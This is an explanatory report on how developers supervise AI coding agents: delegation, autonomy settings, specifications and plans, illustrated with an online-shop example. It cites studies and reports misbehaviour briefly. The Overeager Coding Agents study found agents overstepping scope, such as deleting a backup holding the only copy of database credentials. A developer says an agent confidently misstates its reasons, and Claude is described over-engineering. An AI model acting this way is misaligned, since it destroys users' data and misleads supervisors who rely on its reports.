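# Supervising AI coding agents at speed while keeping enough understanding to intervene

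## What a coding agent does and what its supervisor does

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code, runs commands and reacts to the results in a loop until it stops or someone stops it. Two widely used agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Earlier AI coding tools suggested the next few lines of code, which the programmer accepted or rejected. An agent takes on a whole task, such as fixing a bug or adding a page to a website, and chooses the steps itself.

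The supervisor is the person who sets an agent's task, can stop it, and is responsible for the result. This is typically a software developer who used to write the code and now directs the agent and checks its work. Agents produce code faster than their supervisors can read it, so a supervisor who reads everything gives up much of the speed. But a supervisor who reads nothing may soon know too little about the software to notice or fix a fault.

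### A short run, step by step

Suppose an online shop lets customers combine two discount codes, one for 20% and one for 10%. The second code should apply to the reduced price, so an order of 100 euros should cost 72, but the shop charges 70. A developer opens a coding agent in the folder that holds the shop's code and asks it to find the cause of the wrong total and fix it.

Before typing the request, the developer records a save point, a saved version of the code they can return to if the agent makes a mess. Most teams do this with Git, a program that keeps the history of a set of files and in which a save point is called a commit.

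The language model only takes in text and produces text, and an ordinary program around it does everything else. The model's first output is a request to search the shop's files for the word "discount". The program runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model works from. The model then outputs a request for the file that calculates the total, and the program adds that file to the text too, so at this point the agent has read files but not changed any.

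Next it edits. The model produces a replacement for the faulty line, and the program writes it into the file. A diff, which is a listing of the lines that a change removes and adds, would look like this:

```
- total = price - price * code_a - price * code_b
+ total = price * (1 - code_a) * (1 - code_b)
```

The agent then runs the shop's tests. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the software and compares the result with the correct one. All the tests pass except one, which places an order with two codes, returns it and checks that the refund equals the payment. The error message shows that the customer paid 72 euros and got 70 back. The program passes this message to the model, which is how an agent observes the effect of its work.

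Then the loop repeats. The agent searches for the refund code, finds the old formula in a second file and corrects it there too. It runs the tests again, and this time they all pass.

The model's next request is to send the changed files to the team's shared copy on GitHub, a website where developers store code and work on it together. The developer has allowed the agent to read, edit and test freely, but not to send anything off the computer, so the program stops and shows a permission prompt, a request to approve one action before the agent takes it. This ends the run, the stretch of agent work between two human inputs. A run like this might last a few minutes.

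If the developer approves, the agent sends the files and opens a pull request, a proposed change that goes through review before it joins the main code. Someone looks at the diff, or decides that the passing tests are enough, and merges the change. The developer could have acted earlier by sending a correction while the agent worked, stopping it, or repairing the formula by hand. Any human act that changes the course of the work is an intervention.

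### How fast the changes arrive

One change of this size is easy to read, but the number of changes is a problem. Anthropic (2026), whose engineers work with its own Claude models, reports that changes merged into its main code averaged around 2,500 a day in May 2026 and came to over 30,000 a day in September. The September figure probably describes the busiest days. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), reproduces the company's daily chart, which shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on the 9th. Even 17,000 changes a day are too many for people to read. At five minutes each, they would occupy about 180 people for eight hours every day.

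Agents write most of this code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before Claude Code came out in February 2025, and more than 80% in May 2026. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on the company's stock-market filing, puts the figure at 90% by late October. Jason Clinton wrote in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Anthropic's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

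Anthropic builds the agent in question and is an extreme case, but the rise goes well beyond it. Developers on GitHub merged an average of 43.2 million pull requests a month in 2025, according to that year's *Octoverse*, GitHub's annual report. A year later, GitHub showed a chart on which the monthly number reaches 220 million, which Willison (2026) saw from the audience and reported in *71 posts tagged “agentic-engineering”*. Agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and of more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). These figures count pull requests, which can change one line or ten thousand, and do not measure the quality of the resulting software.

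### Supervisory control, from autopilots to agents

People supervised fast automatic machines long before coding agents existed. The engineer Thomas Sheridan called the way a person directs equipment such as an aircraft autopilot or an industrial robot "human supervisory control", and divided it into five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn.

A pilot using an autopilot is an example. In the planning stage, the pilot considers what the autopilot can do and decides on the route, the limits and the general strategy. In the teaching stage, the pilot translates that plan into commands the machine can execute, such as a list of waypoints and altitudes. The pilot then monitors the instruments while the machine flies. If something is off, the pilot intervenes by entering new commands or taking the controls. After the flight, the pilot learns by thinking over what happened, and plans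 the next flight differently. The scheme has a short loop between intervening and teaching, and a long one that runs through learning back to planning.

An autopilot flies the course that the pilot entered, but the agent in the shop had much more latitude and went on to change the refund code, which nobody had mentioned to it. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, asked whether Sheridan's stages still describe supervision when the machine decides how to reach the goal. They observed 19 developers with 3 to 26 years of experience. Each developer brought a task from a real project, worked on it with their usual agent for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, and then drew a diagram of how they supervise. The researchers built a first scheme from eight sessions and revised it against the other eleven, dropping one stage and adding one loop, which left seven stages.

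They then applied the scheme to Reddit, where they studied 102 threads with 12,912 comments, nearly all from two forums for users of Claude Code and Codex. In a first sample of 30 threads, they marked 1,114 passages that described one of the stages. The last column of the table gives the number of passages for each stage.

| Stage | What the supervisor does | Counterpart in Sheridan's scheme | Passages |
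|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits, success criteria and approach, often over several drafts | Plan, together with the first round of Teach | 204 |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes as they appear | Monitor | 73 |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | None | 74 |
| Review | Inspects the diff, runs tests and tries out the finished feature | Part of Monitor | 366 |
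| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Teach, after an intervention | 127 |
| Manual fix | Corrects the code by hand | Intervene, by taking direct control | 40 |
| Update assets | Writes lessons into files that will guide later work | Learn | 230 |

The first change is that teaching is mostly no longer a separate step. Sheridan's supervisor made a plan and then had to translate it for the machine. A coding agent can act on ordinary language, so a sufficiently detailed plan already serves as the instruction. The developer teaches only by correcting the agent, after seeing the result and realising that the plan left something out. The plan therefore matters more, and developers in the study went over it several times, sometimes with a second AI model as critic, before they let the agent start.

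Waiting is new because an agent can work for a long time without human input. Some participants used the time to plan the next task or supervise another agent, and one said he sometimes just watches YouTube. Developers can also alternate between monitoring and waiting within a run. One reads the agent's output for a while, does something else, then comes back and stops the agent if something looks badly wrong.

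Finally, the developers treated review as a separate job from monitoring, one that begins when the agent has finished, whereas Sheridan counted the assessment of results as part of monitoring. They separated the two because a plan never holds everything its author meant. The agent fills the gaps by guessing, and the guesses become visible only in the finished work. Developers rarely finish reviewing in one pass. One of them first checks which tests pass, then clicks around in the new feature to see whether it breaks. If it does, the developer prompts the agent again or fixes the fault by hand, then reviews once more.

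The seven stages describe the job well, but the study doesn't show which way of moving through them works best. Forty minutes is short compared with a real project. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have influenced the participants' diagrams by showing them Sheridan's scheme first. The Reddit material can't correct for this, because a language model first searched the forums for passages that fit one of the seven stages, and the researchers kept the threads with the most hits. A stage missing from the scheme therefore had little chance of turning up. The counts also don't measure working hours, since people write on forums about whatever occupies or annoys them.

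A separate group of researchers reached a similar picture from interviews a year earlier. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke with 17 developers in July and August 2025, for about an hour each, and published the results in June 2026. Twelve of the 17 used agents every day. The researchers distinguished four forms of oversight:

- A priori control comes before the agent has a task. The developer configures what it may do, for instance with a list of things it must never delete, and maintains a file of standing instructions about the project.
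- Co-planning is work that developer and agent do together before any code exists, such as drafting the design and cutting a large task into small ones that can each have their own tests.
- Real-time monitoring means watching the agent's log or its written reasoning during the work, and pausing or stopping it.
- Post hoc review covers everything after the agent has finished, from reading the diff to asking for repairs.

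Half of the items on this list come before the agent writes any code. Earlier research treated oversight mostly as watching and checking, but these developers also worked to prevent errors they had seen before. The two schemes connect here, because the instruction files that Park and colleagues saw developers update after one task serve as a priori control over the next.

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted. The researchers suspect the tasks were too small to need monitoring, since the agent finished before there was much to watch. By the summer of 2026, some developers on Reddit described leaving agents alone for days. Developers seem to do little monitoring because short runs don't need it and long runs make it tedious.

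These findings also warrant some caution. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and they had generous budgets for AI use. The interviewer asked what developers did before, during and after the agent's work, so the order of the four forms partly reflects the questions. All 17 described the agents of mid-2025.

### What the supervisor still knows

Sheridan's last stage was meant to improve the supervisor's own understanding. In the newer scheme, the developer writes the lesson into a file, where the agent will find it next time. That is useful, but none of the seven stages now exists mainly to teach the human, who learns as a by-product of planning, watching, reviewing or fixing. Park and colleagues found that developers still feel the need to maintain an understanding of work they had not written. This was one of three demands that ran through several stages,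 along with holding the agent to their intent and enforcing quality. One developer reads the code after each run to maintain a "mental model of how the code works".

This knowledge can be called retained context. It is what the supervisor still knows about the system's purpose, structure and recent changes without asking the agent. In the shop, all the tests passed, and the corrected refund formula matches the corrected price formula. But a customer who bought something last week, under the old rule, paid 70 euros, and the shop will now refund 72. The diff looks like a simple correction to someone who doesn't know that the refund code recalculates the amount instead of looking up what the customer paid. A developer who remembers this has a fair chance of thinking of last week's orders.

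In 1985 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that a program is both its source code and a theory in the minds of the people who build it. This theory covers what the program does, how the code carries out their intentions and how the program can change. Margaret-Anne Storey, a professor of computer science at the University of Victoria, used Naur's argument in February 2026 to explain what is at stake with coding agents. She adds that in most projects nobody holds the whole theory, and fragments of it are spread across many people.

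Storey used it to explain cognitive debt, a term then coming into use for the gap between the understanding people have of their software and the understanding they need to work on it. She contrasted it with technical debt, the established term for hasty design choices that make software harder to change later. Programmers can remove technical debt by improving the code, but cognitive debt is a gap in people's understanding, so it can grow even while an agent writes clean, readable code. How much understanding people need depends on the work. A prototype that will be thrown away after a demonstration needs very little, so a developer can let an agent work freely on it without building up much cognitive debt.

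Storey's main example is a student team in an entrepreneurship course. By the seventh or eighth week, the team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something else. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey went through it with them, no one could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. The example illustrates the condition well, but it covers only one team, and Storey does not mention how much of the code an agent had written. People in a hurry can lose track of their own work too. Researchers have begun running experiments to test whether agents make the loss worse, and by how much.

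A supervisor can ask the agent to summarise changes and explain old code, which Storey counts among the ways to lighten the load. This works less well when the supervisor does not know there is anything to ask about, as with last week's orders. The answer may also be wrong. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that his agent misstates its reasons about a tenth of the time, and so confidently that he cannot tell when. That is a rough impression from 2025, but a supervisor still needs some knowledge from outside the agent to judge its explanations.

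Acquiring such knowledge takes time, which offsets some of the speed gained by using an agent. Reading a diff is slow, and the supervisor has to start over after each correction because the agent may have changed other code as well. Running tests is much quicker. Willison holds that reading every line was never the most effective way to validate a change, and he may well be right about finding errors. But an automated test only catches faults, whereas reading the code also teaches the supervisor about it. A supervisor who merges changes because the tests pass may get correct code and still know less about the system than before.

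The programmer Armin Ronacher, whom Willison quotes, makes the same point about teams. Anyone who wanted to change a colleague's code used to have to read it and ask questions. Ronacher concedes that much of this was waste, but some of it helped people pass on their understanding of the code. Skipping it can make even a trivial change slow. One developer in the 2025 interviews had to spend quite a bit of time working out how an agent's code worked before making a very small change to it, something like a font size.

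## Deciding what to delegate and how much freedom to allow

Before a run begins, the supervisor decides whether to give the task to an agent and what the agent may do without asking. Many developers make both decisions by intuition. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Respondents tended to delegate work that was easy to check, self-contained, boring or throwaway, and kept high-level design and decisions that depended on knowing the organisation.

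A supervisor can make the same judgement more deliberately by asking four questions:

1. Can the supervisor check the result cheaply? Delegation saves time only if checking takes much less effort than doing the work. Otherwise the supervisor can cut the task into smaller parts, find a better check or do it by hand.
2. Can the supervisor undo it? A save point reverses a change to the code, but not a sent email or a payment. An agent can prepare such steps and leave the last one to a person.
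3. What would a mistake cost? An expensive mistake justifies slow checks, such as a second person reading the diff, that would be a waste of time elsewhere.
4. Does the supervisor need to know this part afterwards? If so, they should write it themselves, or at least work out the design and read the code, even if the tests would catch every error.

Whether to delegate a task depends mainly on how much effort it takes to check the result. How freely the agent may act depends on whether its actions can be undone and how much harm a mistake would do, which are easiest to judge together. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a scale of harm from 0 to 10 that combines the two. Overwriting a local scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

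How closely the supervisor takes part depends on how much they need to know. *I still care about the code* (2025), one of a series of articles by technologists at the consultancy Thoughtworks, offers a useful test, which is to imagine being the person called when the software fails at night.

### Three tasks in one shop

Suppose the shop with the two discount codes has three jobs waiting. The owner wants a rough wish-list page to show at a meeting. The developers want more tests for the discount rules. The third job is to make the refund code look up what each customer paid instead of recalculating it.

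| Question | Wish-list prototype | Tests for the discount rules | New refund code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap to check? | Yes, by clicking through it | Mostly, by breaking the code on purpose to see whether a test fails | Partly, since tests cover only the cases someone thought of |
| Possible to undo? | Yes | Yes | The code yes, the payments hardly |
| Cost of a mistake | An awkward moment in the meeting | Later faults slip through | Wrong refunds until someone notices |
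| Needed afterwards? | No | The rules yes, the test code hardly | Yes |

The agent can build the prototype with almost no supervision, as long as the prototype runs separately from the real shop and its customer data. If the owner later wants to put the page on the site, the developer should go through the questions again.

More work also falls into this category when code is quick to produce. Willison recounts a talk by Jenny Wen, who leads design at Anthropic, about design processes meant to keep engineers from spending three months building the wrong thing. If a rough version takes only an afternoon to build, a wrong guess wastes far less time.

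The developer can also delegate the tests to an agent, but should supply the correct amounts, such as 72 euros for the order with two codes. An agent that works out the expected results from the existing code will treat that code's errors as correct. Before the bug fix, it would have written a test requiring the shop to charge 70 euros. Once the tests are written, the developer can temporarily restore the old formula to check whether they fail.

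For the refund code, the agent can find the relevant files, propose a change and try it against the payment company's test system, with no access to the live one. The developer decides what happens to orders from before the bug fix, reads the diff and deploys the change. Anthropic similarly advises that people who let Claude Code run without asking for approval should still review its actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

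### How professionals delegated in 2025

Experienced developers set similar limits when agents were weaker. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues studied developers with at least three years of professional experience. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 developers use agents on their own tasks for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others, whom they found through AI-related projects on GitHub.

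In their written answers, 19 respondents called agents suitable for writing tests and 2 called them unsuitable. For prototypes, 12 called them suitable and none unsuitable. For high-stakes or privacy-sensitive work, none called them suitable and 8 unsuitable. For work that needs specialist knowledge, including business logic (rules particular to a company, such as the shop's discounts), 2 called them suitable and 15 unsuitable. The numbers are small because respondents brought up these tasks unprompted. The survey deliberately sought out people interested in AI, so a general dislike of it is unlikely to explain their caution.

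The developers Huang and colleagues observed gave their agents a median of only 1.8 steps per prompt. Two had plans of 70 or more steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Nine worked in a field they knew and carefully reviewed every change. Three worked on unfamiliar tasks and let the agent lead. They watched its decisions and tried out the program, but did not necessarily read the code. With so few people, these results only weakly suggest that supervisors may read less of the code when a task is unfamiliar.

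No respondent considered agents suitable for completely autonomous work. The developers in the study mostly used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, and agents have since become able to take on much longer tasks. In June 2026 Anthropic cited a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models on long tasks, that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks that would take a person at least 16 hours.

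People have also handed over more, and full delegation is no longer confined to small chores. In Anthropic's staff survey of August 2025, more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. In September 2026 the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The first figure comes from employees' impressions and the second is a company estimate, so they don't measure the same thing.

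### How much freedom developers allow in 2026

The most detailed recent account is *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 203 users of coding agents. The researchers recruited participants in August and September 2026, first through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn. They then used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to reach more people outside North America.

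The researchers discarded 380 of the 583 survey submissions they received. Of those, 251 came through social media and were completed in under 13 minutes, too fast for a questionnaire meant to take 20 to 30. Five came from respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models, and another contained an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

The remaining sample doesn't represent developers in general. Almost two-thirds lived in the United States, and only about half worked as software developers or engineers. The results also rely on participants' reports of their own habits. However, the findings on autonomy held in both groups of recruits, so screening the social media group probably didn't produce them.

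The most common reason for working without an agent, chosen by 59%, was that doing the task by hand would be faster or easier. Similarly, 38% said that guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task itself. A developer who already knows which line is wrong may as well fix it by hand. About half (51%) gave up some speed and kept work for themselves because they wanted to understand the problem deeply or practise a skill.

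For the work they did delegate, respondents rated how much autonomy they gave the agent, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. The share who gave a 4 or 5 was 53% for testing, 51% for documentation, 39% for security and compliance, and 34% for planning. The order was much the same in 2025, but ratings for every activity ranged from 1 to 5. For example, 13% let the agent plan independently, and 12% closely supervised its testing.

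Because each respondent rated several of 11 activities, Wu and colleagues could use a statistical model to estimate how much of this spread came from the person and how much from the activity. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the spread, measured as variance, and differences between activities explained 2.1%.

Individual developers may still treat activities differently, because the remaining 70.3% of the variance includes the distinctions each developer draws, along with measurement error. If one developer trusts an agent with tests but not documentation, and another does the reverse, their preferences cancel out in the averages. The activities are also broad enough to hide differences within them. "Testing" covers tests for both prototypes and refunds, and a mistake in the refund tests does far more harm.

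An earlier survey seems to give a different answer. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from 448 Microsoft developers about how much autonomy they would accept from AI, and found that it depended on the kind of work. Compared with coding, the odds of accepting more autonomy were about two-thirds higher for testing, review and security, and less than half as high for design and planning.

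But people differed widely there too. The kind of work and the developer's experience and attitudes together accounted for about 7% of the variation in answers. Including differences between individual developers raised this to 49%. How important developers considered a task made no measurable difference to the autonomy they would accept, but they were less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed and identified with.

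### What a team can agree on

This is awkward for a team, because a wrong refund costs the shop the same no matter who supervised the agent. Wu and colleagues advise teams to agree on which actions an agent may take freely, which need approval, and who checks the effects.

A shared standard can set different levels of freedom for different tasks. The survey behind *Hedwig* (2026), a design for agents with adjustable autonomy, found that the same programmer may want strict oversight for some files or actions and much lighter oversight for others. The shop's team might ban agents from the live payment system, require a second person to review refund code, and let each developer decide how closely to supervise prototypes.

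Developers have the most reason to agree on how much freedom to give an agent when nobody can undo its mistakes. Elsewhere, their differences may be harmless or even sensible, since a developer who knows the code well can safely allow more. Wu and colleagues didn't measure how the work turned out, so their survey can't show that the more permissive developers made more mistakes.

A team can also make it safer to give an agent more freedom. Wu and colleagues asked people what would persuade them to allow this. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned more reliable agents, and 59% mentioned limits on what the agent can touch, a clear view of what it does, or a way to reverse it. A team can provide some of these safeguards without waiting for a better model. For example, if the agent deletes records from a copy of the customer database, the team only has to make another copy.

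### Approving more and interrupting more

As developers gain experience, they also give agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses Claude Code records from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, stopping the agent in about 9% of its runs, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

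Rising trust alone would explain the approvals but not the interruptions. Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it happens, so they can refuse a bad one and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and stop it when it goes wrong or needs redirecting.

This explanation is plausible, but there are others. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people finding the setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user and may have worked differently from the start. Interruptions also don't always prevent a mistake. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply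 missing technical context or a correction, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Stepping in after an agent acts works only if the supervisor can still undo the damage. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions, about half of them in software engineering, Anthropic classed 0.8%, such as sending an email to a customer, as irreversible. A supervisor can therefore let most actions go ahead and require advance approval only for the few that can't be undone. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions, so the percentage is an estimate.

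Automatic approval is becoming normal. By June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off, according to Anthropic's article on auto mode. This figure covers all users, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier separate figures for new and experienced users. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode, in which a second AI system blocks risky actions, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Automatic approval therefore no longer shows that a supervisor has chosen to trust the agent. The article doesn't report whether people still interrupt the agent as often.

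### What successful supervisors know

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model identified the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

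The model also rated each user's expertise in their task, from novice to expert. It considered how precise the instructions were, what the user asked Claude to check, and whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. The rating measures expertise in the task, not programming in general. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow and notice when the script mishandles the end of the month.

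A typical expert prompt set off 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice prompt. Experts also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user appeared to have achieved their goal and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved code. Novices achieved this in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level and above. Most of the gain therefore came from a working knowledge of the subject rather than deep mastery.

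Expertise also helped when something went wrong. In sessions with errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

A background in programming made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. The study doesn't show whether the code was useful later, or whether someone without a programming background could maintain it.

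The link between expertise and success may also be weaker than it looks. The model rated both from the same transcript, so a user who gave clear orders may have been rated as expert partly because the work went well. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type, value and subject, which addresses the possibility that experts choose easier tasks, but not the possibility that success raised the expertise ratings.

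Still, it makes sense that knowledge of the subject helps, because it makes checking faster. An accountant can see that a month-end total is wrong, while a programmer who knows nothing about bookkeeping may need an hour to find out. One security engineer at Anthropic described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like an idea from a very talented junior colleague, and it took experience to see the danger. A team can therefore choose supervisors by what they know, for example by giving the refund code to someone who knows how the shop's refunds work.

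## Writing the specification and agreeing the plan

A specification is a written statement of what the work must achieve, what it must leave alone and how the supervisor will judge the result. A plan sets out the steps and design the agent proposes for meeting the specification. Both may fit into one message for a small task, but they can fill several files for a large one. Developers use the term "spec-driven development" for writing these files before any code.

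Developers put a lot of effort into planning because it can save them work later. Park and colleagues divide supervision into seven stages, starting with planning. They found forum users who stopped watching their agents once the plan was good enough and waited for the result. One reported that a tight plan for the design and the tests let the agent finish in a single pass. However, people like to post about their successes, and the researchers did not measure whether more planning led to fewer corrections.

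Planning also makes developers decide what they want. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development. Agents drafted most of the specifications, but some practitioners realized from the drafts what they had not yet decided. One reads each draft asking, "is that what I want?" The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from this thinking and not from the agent having the file. They suggest testing this by having developers write a specification, withholding it from the agent, and seeing how the work turns out.

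If they are right, a supervisor who neither writes nor reads the specification gains little understanding from it. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student software projects, found six in which agents had committed every specification. Some students had dictated the contents in detail, but one prompt was just "you can write the spec". The records don't show how closely the students read the resulting specifications.

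### How a vague request goes wrong

Customers of the online shop log in with an email address and a password, and at present anyone can try as many passwords as they like. The developer could type "limit failed login attempts" and let the agent start. The agent could meet that request in several ways that would harm the shop:

- It counts attempts per internet connection, so one forgetful person locks out everyone in the same office.
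- It locks the account until a member of staff unlocks it. Anyone who knows a customer's email address can then shut that customer out.
- It keeps the count in the memory of a single server. The shop runs on two, so an attacker gets twice as many attempts, and every restart sets the count back to zero.
- It shows "account locked" only for addresses that have an account, which reveals to an attacker who shops there.

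The agent's own tests could pass in all four cases, because it would write them to match its reading of the request.

The agent decides whatever a prompt leaves out. *Being a Long Prompter* (UW PLSE, 2026), a post from a programming-languages group at the University of Washington, separates the details an author doesn't care about from those they were too lazy to write down or hadn't realised they cared about. The shop's developer may not mind what the agent calls a database column, but they would mind the locked-out office, which may not occur to them until a customer complains.

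A developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that a "high level plan" produces "high level code". In his example, someone describes a route from X to Y with a stop at T, and the agent builds only those three points into the program. An experienced programmer would have realised that the program also needs the length of the stop.

### The login specification in full

A fuller version of the request might look like this:

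```
SITUATION
Customers log in with an email address and a password. Nothing limits
the number of wrong passwords, and last week someone tried 4,000 on
one account. The shop runs on two servers that share one database.

GOAL
After 5 wrong passwords for one email address within 15 minutes, refuse
every login for that address for the next 15 minutes. A successful
login sets the count back to 0.

NON-GOALS
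No picture puzzles, no codes by text message, no new page design.

FILES YOU MAY CHANGE
auth/login.py, tests/test_login_limit.py (new), and one new file that
adds a table to the database.

BEHAVIOUR THAT MUST NOT CHANGE
- Customers who are already logged in stay logged in.
- Customers can reset a forgotten password at any time.
- No reply shows whether an email address has an account.

ACCEPTANCE TESTS
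1. When a user enters four wrong passwords and then the right one,
   twice in a row, both logins succeed.
2. After five wrong passwords, the shop refuses the right one.
3. If the right password in test 2 comes 16 minutes later, the
   login succeeds.
4. After three wrong passwords on one server and two on the other,
   both servers refuse the next login.
5. Wrong passwords get the same replies whether or not the address
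   has an account.
6. All existing tests pass, and you have not edited them.

STOP AND ASK IF
- you need to change any other file or add a library;
- an existing test fails and you cannot fix the cause in these files;
- a customer could meet a case that these rules do not cover.
```

The situation helps the agent fill gaps in the rest of the specification. From the line about two servers, it can work out that keeping a count in one server's memory won't work. The goal then describes the result in numbers anyone can check. Osmani's *Prompt Engineering* makes the same point with another login problem, contrasting "fix the login" with a request that names the page, the kind of password it wrongly rejects, the file to repair and the tests to add.

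Non-goals and the list of files keep the agent from doing more than the developer wants. One forum user in the study by Park and colleagues writes these down before prompting the agent and calls them a "change contract".

There is experimental evidence that such limits work. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code 76 harmless tasks in two versions, which differed only in whether they included a passage stating what the agent was and wasn't allowed to do. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of the tasks when the passage was missing and in none when it was included. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing some rubbish, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of the live database's access details. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but Claude Code deleted everything.

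The researchers designed the tasks to contain such traps, so agents probably overstep less often in ordinary work. In a larger test of about 7,500 runs, removing the passage raised the rate of overstepping by 12 to 17 percentage points for every model they compared across agents.

The section on behaviour that must not change covers things the agent might break without noticing, such as the password reset. Osmani (2026), in *Your AI coding agents need a manager*, would also list constraints on speed, security and style, and point the agent to existing code to imitate.

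Acceptance tests deserve the most care, because the agent will work until they pass. Test 4 fails if the two servers keep separate counts, and test 1 fails if a successful login doesn't reset the count. Agarwal and colleagues advise people to write or approve these criteria themselves, even if agents produce everything else. When one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three.

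The last part lists the cases in which the agent must come back to the developer. Osmani also says an agent should stop and report what is blocking it if it has made no significant progress in 15 minutes.

### How much detail to include

The login specification mostly leaves the design of the code to the agent. The toolmakers whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed generally recommend this, but the researchers estimate that 77.6% of the specifications in 266 active public projects include details of how to build the software, such as function names or library versions. Including such details is sensible when the agent can't find them itself, as with the error codes of an internal system. But they go out of date quickly. Reorganising the code may change every function name without changing the rule about five attempts.

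It is hard to know in advance how much detail an agent needs. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they over-explain simple things, such as telling the agent to use Python in a project that is obviously in Python, and forget to mention requirements they take for granted, such as security and performance. The UW PLSE post favors saying too much, since a superfluous detail usually does no harm. It describes dictating a long, rambling prompt and having the agent study the code and write an engineering guide of 500 lines or more, which the developer then revises until it is right.

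That works if the author reads all 500 lines, but many people don't. Most of the tool users in the study by Agarwal and colleagues read only parts of specifications or had other agents review them. A participant in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) doubted that anyone would want to read everything that agents produce. Partial reading does less damage if people read the parts that state their intent, so the goal and the acceptance tests should be easy to find.

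### Testing the plan before the agent starts

Once the specification is written, the developer can ask the agent for a plan and read it before the agent edits anything. Checking the plan is worthwhile because a poor one can hurt the agent's performance more than having none. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) found this in an analysis of 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a research agent, using four language models and eight variations of the plan. The standard plan helped the agent solve more problems.

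Developers can find gaps by having the agent interview them. Some of the forum users do this with a saved command called "grill-me", which makes the agent ask questions until it has no more. Ronacher (2025) copies the agent's questions into a text editor, answers them there and repeats this for several rounds until he is reasonably happy with the file.

In the login example, a useful question would be whether a password reset lifts the block, because the specification allows a reset at any time but leaves this open. If the agent guesses wrong, a customer who has just chosen a new password can't use it for another 15 minutes. The developer decides that a reset should lift the block, since only someone who can read the customer's email can complete one, and adds a seventh acceptance test.

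A second model can also criticise the plan. One forum user has Claude write it and Codex review it, and lets them go back and forth until they agree. Another has two models write separate plans and merges the best ideas. This can catch a technical slip, such as keeping a count in one server's memory. But two models that work from the same specification can overlook the same gap, so their agreement is weak evidence that the plan meets the shop's needs. A model reviewing a plan can also ask for too much. Willison quotes Anthropic's account of building its new source control system, in which engineers had to stop Claude from over-engineering parts of the system in response to hypothetical concerns.

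The developer can instead supply the core of the solution as pseudocode, an outline of the program's logic in ordinary language:

```
if the address is blocked: refuse, without checking the password
else if the password is right: clear the count and log the customer in
else: record the failure
      if that makes 5 in the last 15 minutes: block for 15 minutes
```

These lines clarify a point the specification left unclear. The program doesn't record attempts during a block, so an attacker can't prolong the block by continuing to guess, but can start a new block when it ends. After seeing this in four lines, the developer may reconsider the design before any code exists. One forum user gives agents pseudocode to fill in partly to make sure he knows the design himself.

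### What rejected plans show

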